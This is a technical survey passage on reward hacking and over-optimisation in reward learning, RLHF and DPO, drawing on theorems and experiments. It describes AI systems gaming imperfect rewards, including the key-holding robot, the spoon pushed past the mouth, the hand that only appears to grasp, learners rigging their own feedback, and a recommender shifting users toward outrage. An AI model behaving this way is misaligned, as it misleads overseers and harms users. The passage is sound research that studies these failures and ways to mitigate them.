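A small error in the learned reward can also do great harm if the system can exploit it at every step. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward gives a little credit for reaching a state that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose a robot earns 100 for opening a vault, which it can do about once every 1,000 steps. The learned reward also gives it 1 for every step it spends holding the key. Opening the vault earns about 0.1 per step and holding the key earns 1, so the robot holds the key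 forever instead of opening the vault. The error is only 1% of the reward for the goal, and a rater could easily cause it by approving when the robot picks up the key, which is a sensible thing to do.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty protects the true reward depends partly on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $t$ grows. Incomes and financial returns tend to be heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not.

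Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. This policy behaves almost exactly as before but occasionally gives a reply with an enormous score. It can add 10 to the average by raising the chance of an error above $t$ in the learned reward to $10/t$. The table gives the KL divergence when the original chance of such an error is $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

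| Error above | New chance | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original model needed for the same gain approaches zero as the errors become more extreme. With the light tail, extreme replies are so improbable under the original model that the divergence needed stays near 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the assistant gives its usual replies 99.999% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless the rare replies are disastrous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

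They prove a much better outcome when the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent. If the true reward also has no upper limit, it rises without limit as λ approaches zero. For instance, if both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, training raises the average of each by 1/λ, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, only a fifth of the gain is real, but more optimisation still never reduces the true reward.

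Independence between error and true quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only replies of ordinary quality have errors. The highest scores then go to ordinary replies with large errors, and selecting for high scores leaves true quality within one standard deviation of the average. Real errors probably depend on quality, since a feature such as length can raise the score while making the reply worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why earlier experiments found over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed.

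The experiments used two open models. In one test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search algorithm was also used to look for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

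The theorem proves that a bad policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to raise both the learned reward and the KL divergence, which may allow true reward to rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do, because they expect the system to gain more there from making its rare hacks more extreme than from improving its usual replies.

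Capping the learned reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can also hide differences between extreme outcomes. For example, capped rewards would penalise a stock-trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a bad one. Heavy tails are therefore most worrying where the true reward is also heavy-tailed, because a cap would then remove differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues prove a result similar to catastrophic Goodhart for another form of optimisation, in which a system picks at random among replies above a very high score.

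### Things the reward leaves out

Omitting a feature from a learned reward can cause harm even if the reward is right about everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose reward covers only some of the things people value, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs between them.

In their main example, a recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because measuring diversity is costly and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

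Suppose the recommender starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two rewarded attributes, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when the rewarded attributes reach 7 each. At the maximum of the learned reward, they are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are 0, and the total is 14.1. Because the total rises at first, it is hard to notice that the learned reward omits diversity and well-being.

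Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising a reward that omits some of the attributes people care about eventually settles, it drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible level. Any amount left over is a resource it could have used to increase the rewarded attributes. They also prove that the total loss can grow without limit exactly when gains in some attributes cannot compensate for ever larger losses in another and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If people would trade the attributes one for one without limit, and resources allowed it, a lopsided result could be worth as much as a balanced one.

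When this result's conditions hold, every path that fully optimises the incomplete reward ends badly, whereas the theorems about inversions and heavy tails are worst-case results. The conditions are more plausible for a recommender that competes for people's limited attention than for an assistant whose replies can be polite without being less accurate. Real training also usually stops before the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from the system, at least in theory, if they keep revising its reward as the neglected attributes decline.

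### Learners that influence their own reward

In the cases above, the learned reward stays fixed while the system optimises it. If the system keeps learning its reward as it acts, its actions can change the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. The child can get a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if it is to become a doctor.

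If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's policy changes the reward it can expect to learn. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the answer depends only on a fact about the world, which asking either parent reveals.

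A learner may even accept a guaranteed loss of reward to rig the learning process so that it is judged by an easier standard. Suppose that reaching the mother lowers the reward by 2, whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her gives 10 − 2 = 8 by the banker's standard, and asking the father gives 1 by the doctor's, so the child asks the mother. This choice is worse by both standards, because the trip lowers a banker's reward from 10 to 8 and a doctor's from 1 to −1.

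A learner that cannot change the expected reward function can still have an incentive to manipulate its reward. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward still has a 50% chance of being for a white win and a 50% chance of being for a black win, so the process counts as unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also offer a method based on counterfactuals for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

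*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, warns that even a system that starts with a prior and updates it on evidence can have this problem. If its designers make a poor choice of which facts count as evidence about preferences, the system may be able to produce favourable evidence itself.

Rigging is possible only if a system can affect its future feedback and takes that feedback into account when it plans. Two-stage RLHF prevents rigging during policy training because the reward model is already fixed. The risk is greater for a system that keeps learning from its users, especially if it can choose whom to ask or how to phrase its questions.

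### Preferences that change under influence

A system can also change what people want, so there may be no fixed true reward to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. Each person's reward function depends on a parameter θ, which may represent their current tastes and which the system's actions can change. The same event can then be good by a person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones.

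Suppose someone values a day of thoughtful articles at 5 and a day of outrage at 1, but would come to value outrage at 8 after ten days of it. Over 100 days, articles are worth 500. If each day is scored by the person's tastes at the time, outrage is worth 730 (10 for the first ten days and 720 for the other ninety). By the person's original tastes, it is worth only 100. A system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs would therefore choose outrage and change the person's tastes, while a system that respects the original tastes would choose articles.

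Knowing the person's tastes perfectly at every moment would not settle which tastes to use as the standard. Always following the original tastes would also prevent welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy an instrument after months of dull practice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when tastes can change. Whether they do so in a given system depends partly on how far into the future rewards count during training. In the example, a system that maximised each day's satisfaction separately would never start showing outrage, because on the first day the articles would satisfy the person more than outrage would.

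## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The hackability theorems imply that almost any imperfect learned reward can conflict with the true one, but only experiments can show how often this conflict arises in training. This is hard to measure with human raters, whose true reward is unknown, so many researchers choose the true reward themselves. They use it to generate comparisons or demonstrations, hide it from the learning method, and then use it to score the resulting policy. Simulated raters also cost very little, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one condition at a time.

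Most of the early evidence was anecdotal. For instance, the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp an object comes from a 2017 project in which Christiano and colleagues trained systems on people's comparisons of short clips. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) lists similar anecdotes from Atari games, robot navigation and language models, and presents its own experiments as the first systematic study of the problem.

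### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. For each task, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and made it take random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave them 324 trajectories of very mixed quality. They compared every pair by true reward, which produced 52,326 error-free comparisons. They trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the learned reward.

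| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate of policy trained on learned reward | Success rate of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful policy did (277 against 124 in Feeding). Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward well and did not cause the failure.

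In Feeding, the learned reward depended on the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In most of the recorded trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where a lower value means the spoon is closer to the mouth. The new policy lowered the value further by moving the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. By spinning the arm much faster than any in the data, the policy got more reward from this bonus than it could have got by reaching the target.

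These failures are called causal confusion, because the learned reward relies on something that accompanied success in the data but did not cause it. More data helped in some tasks. The Feeding robot succeeded 6% of the time after 780 comparisons, 44% after 7,140 and 60% after 52,326. But in Reacher, the same increase in data raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%, and the average true reward fell. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the larger datasets made the learned reward roughly right.

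Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles. This greatly improved results in Reacher but did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. Hiding a relevant input was very harmful. When the reward model had no information about the food itself, the Feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the task was still possible.

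Policies also became much worse when the simulated rater was Boltzmann-rational and mislabelled about 3% of the comparisons, even though the learned reward still predicted new comparisons well. Adding more comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policies even worse. The proof that Boltzmann-rational mistakes can be informative assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the network apparently found spurious features that explained some of the mistakes.

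Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards using a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping. The reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free comparisons on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). When they penalised policies for leaving the training data, performance became even worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

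### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

A learned reward can produce a good policy once and fail when it is used to train another. Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. Raters compare clips of the policy's behavior, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this policy the sampler. Once the sampler had finished training, they froze the reward and used it to train a second policy, the relearner, from scratch. If the reward described the goal properly, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

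In HalfCheetah, every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. Samplers that trained for longer performed better, but relearners trained on the resulting reward models performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model gets little evidence about how to progress from bad running to good. The sampler no longer needs that evidence, but a relearner does because it starts by moving at random.

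A second experiment shows how the learned reward can be wrong in places the sampler rarely visits. The agent moves through a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and earns reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers soon stayed there, so the comparisons included little data from the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places in the outer room very high scores by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures in this grid, but ensembles need testing on harder tasks.

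Not every learned reward fails in this way. In a simpler grid, training the sampler for longer did not visibly harm relearners. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management all reached near-optimal performance. But the glucose policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair.

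McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards cannot train new policies is really learning a policy, with the reward as a temporary aid. Such a method may be good enough if engineers keep the policy and discard the reward. But the result undermines Russell's case for learning rewards, because the learned rewards did not transfer even to a new learner in the same environment.

### The over-optimisation laws

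No simulator contains a true reward for language models, and collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained on human judgements in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023)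 explains, real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

In these experiments the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well when they measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is

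$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β (unrelated to the rationality coefficient) sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the reinforcement-learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

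The table shows gains calculated from the best-of-n formula with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Drafts per question | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
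| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at about 150 drafts. A user who gets the best of 60,000 drafts is hardly better off than one who gets the best of four, and at about 24 million drafts the whole gain would be gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right for very small amounts of training, because its slope is infinite at zero, but it fitted the rest of the curve better than the alternatives they tried. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits training without a reward model.

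The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its number of parameters, and larger proxies over-optimised less. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 would raise the peak from 1.00 to 1.25 and move it from about 150 drafts to about 1,400. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

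Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that larger policies are no better at exploiting reward models.

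A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a lower divergence, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same scores, which makes KL divergence a poor way to compare methods. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a safe KL limit for one method is safe for the other.

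Optimisation would not have lowered the gold score if true quality and the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, so the decline helps to narrow down the cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length even in replies so long that extra length no longer helps.

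### More data and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, $M$, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score each proxy could reach rose roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

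Their explanation treats the true rewards of different replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of $m$ draws is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and only a share $p$ of these are relevant to any one question. The comparisons reveal nothing about other replies, so a policy whose KL divergence is at most $K$ can gain no more than

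$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If the fitted curve continued, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the fit barely distinguishes them. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, explaining 57% and 80%. The conclusion that returns diminish steeply is therefore safer than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train any policies.

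Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training is another way to use data, because the reward model then learns about the replies that the latest policy gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ equal rounds cover a total distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score should be higher than after a single round by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

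On this prediction, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to compare replies to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy on these comparisons, and optimised the policy against that proxy with reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most versions of the method improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed slight over-optimisation after the fourth.

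Results depended heavily on what was carried over from one round to the next. Training each proxy reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Continuing from the previous round's policy often failed because the policy did not recover from over-optimisation in an early round. New comparisons can correct the reward model, but the policy can still keep what it learned from an earlier, worse one.

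### Images and edited reward models

Using a larger model does not eliminate reward hacking when the reward omits part of the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A separate model with 235 billion parameters judged whether each response did the task. It classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking. It still judged the largest model's responses worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases.

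A reward that also checked the answer against a reference reduced the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%. Adding a check for visual evidence then raised the smallest model's rate from 25.5% to 27.7%, because the check looked only for keywords. The rewards were automatic rules, so the results are about optimising an imperfect reward, not learning one from people. The judge came from the same model family as the policies and may have shared some of their mistakes about images.

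Engineers who find a flaw in a reward model often edit it, but usually have to run the whole training again to learn whether the edit worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to predict the result in advance. They draw several replies to each question from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. If replies with more headings than the others gain from the edit, the policy should start using more headings. In symbols, the predicted change in a feature $f$ is

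$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\, r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big],$$

where the covariance is across replies to the same question $x$, and κ reflects how much training follows.

To test this, Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to value headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than it originally did. They fixed their forecasts before running reinforcement learning 54 times from six starting policies. The forecasts gave a consistent direction for 20 changes in formatting, and all 20 changes went in the forecast direction. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, lists and length changed after 200 training steps. Under a rule set in advance, these figures exclude two of the eight edits because the replies in those runs became extremely long.

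Predicting whether an edit would reduce over-optimisation was harder. Two stronger reward models supplied the gold score. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, although real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. An engineer who judged an edit by a short trial run could therefore choose one that eventually widens the gap.

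### When the true reward is itself a model

A gold model has its own errors, and these become part of the true reward in the experiments. Gao and colleagues list the replies that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reply chosen from 10 drafts was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The one chosen from 100 was about tornadoes and scored −0.34. The one chosen from 30,000 explained that potholes let water in and damage vehicles, and it scored 0.55. Few people would call the pothole reply the best of the three, but it has the highest true reward in the experiment.

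The design therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people prefer. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may make similar mistakes. If both overrate long replies, training will make the replies longer and both scores will rise, so the experiment will record an improvement. The language models in the study were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expect that the laws may break down for systems that can.

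Simulated raters are also more dependable than people. In one test by Aouad and colleagues, random noise reversed about a third of the labels, but the peak score still followed roughly the same curve. Random errors tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, whereas a tired or misled person may make errors that all lean the same way. Tien and colleagues simulated some systematic habits, such as giving more weight to the end of a clip, but their raters still had access to the true reward of everything that happened. People were misled when the robotic hand blocked the camera's view, but such a rater could not have been, because it would have taken the hand's position directly from the simulator.

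## Experiments with training on comparisons without a reward model

Researchers have found over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. They have also found that DPO can make a model less likely to produce the replies people preferred.

### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which reweights the starting policy by exp(reward/λ) and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

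$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two replies' rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\lambda \log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody can compute cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues therefore leave it out and put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Researchers call the result the implicit reward:

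$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \lambda\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

DPO minimises the usual loss on comparisons, with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The implicit reward is positive for replies that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

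### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it does not determine how likely either reply should be. Suppose λ = 1 and an assistant has three possible replies to the question about South Africa's president. Raters compared only the Ramaphosa and Zuma replies and preferred the Ramaphosa one. The table shows three policies that training could produce.

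| Reply | Before training | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa (preferred) | 40% | 64% | 40% | 8% |
| Zuma (rejected) | 40% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| Mandela (never compared) | 20% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

All three policies make the Ramaphosa reply four times as likely as the Zuma reply, so they have the same loss. Under policy C the assistant usually gives a wrong answer that no rater saw, and the correct answer has become five times less likely.

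Adding the same amount to every reply's reward would change nothing, which is why $Z(x)$ drops out of the derivation. But a typical dataset has only two replies to each question, and lowering the implicit rewards of both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged but moves probability to other replies.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred replies while the loss is also falling. Displacement is benign if the probability shifts to equally good replies and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

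Earlier researchers had attributed drops in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case too simple for most of these explanations to apply. They trained three language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to prefer one single-word answer over another on a single prompt. For each pair of words, the preferred word's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

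Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Results were similar without the preliminary fine-tuning.

This follows from how a language model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word). The model represents the text so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and has another vector for each token. Multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the results gives the token's score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. DPO shifts the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

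Suppose the vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The shift is (1, −1), which changes the scores by −2, −4 and +2. If the three words started with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, they end at about 25%, 0.2% and 75%. The probability of "No" has risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now more likely than either. This happens because "Never" is a stronger version of "No" in this example, so a shift away from "Never" is also a shift towards "Yes".

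For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's own vectors. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the text vectors at each position in the preferred and rejected replies, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the same multiply-and-add operation. The derivation treats these vectors as if training could change each one freely, which is a simplification, but the score predicted real training well. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, higher-scoring subsets always produced more displacement. Low-scoring subsets made the preferred replies more likely. Counting how many edits turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement.

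### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and another model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to harmful replies, and a reward model chose between replies with the same label. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

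The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over the other made both less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful replies. The models also refused less often when Razin and colleagues trained them only on pairs of two harmful replies.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusal rates drop again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

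Preferred replies can become less probable during training without the model getting worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that engineers often fine-tune the starting policy on the preferred replies first. Those replies are then typical of the starting policy, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In the paper's experiments, the quality of summaries rose at first as the preferred replies' probabilities fell, and declined only later. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following. Refusals are an exception because the alternative to a refusal is often a harmful answer.

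### Later explanations and fixes

Displacement also affects SimPO, a later variant that drops the starting policy from the loss and adjusts for length. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace the problem in both methods to the missing $Z(x)$. They add a penalty for changing the two replies' combined probability:

$$\mu \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

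where μ sets the penalty's strength and the bar means that they adjust each probability for the reply's length. In the South African example, the Ramaphosa and Zuma replies start with a combined 80%. Only policy A keeps that total, so the penalty favours it over the other two. The same property could be a drawback when both replies are harmful, since the total ought to fall.

Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a reply was typically about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole reply about 22,000 times less likely, even if no other token changes. This helps explain how an assistant's writing can improve while the probability of the preferred replies falls sharply. They report that the penalty improved the same model's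 scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, by more than 20% in relative terms.

A different fix changes the KL penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty objective, whose penalty counts only the replies in the dataset. If $t$ is a reply's new probability divided by its old one, the KL divergence is the sum of $t \log t$ over all replies, weighted by their old probabilities, and $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. When the sum covers every reply, lowering some probabilities raises others, which adds at least as much to the sum as the lowering removes. When it covers only the compared replies, it falls as their probabilities drop toward 37% of their starting values. They also prove that if some unseen reply has at least as high a reward,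 every optimal policy for the faulty objective gives both compared replies at most about 37% of their starting probability.

The SquaredPO loss of Pipano and colleagues replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This removes the incentive to lower the probability of both replies, but the theorem still does not guarantee that the preferred reply will become more likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

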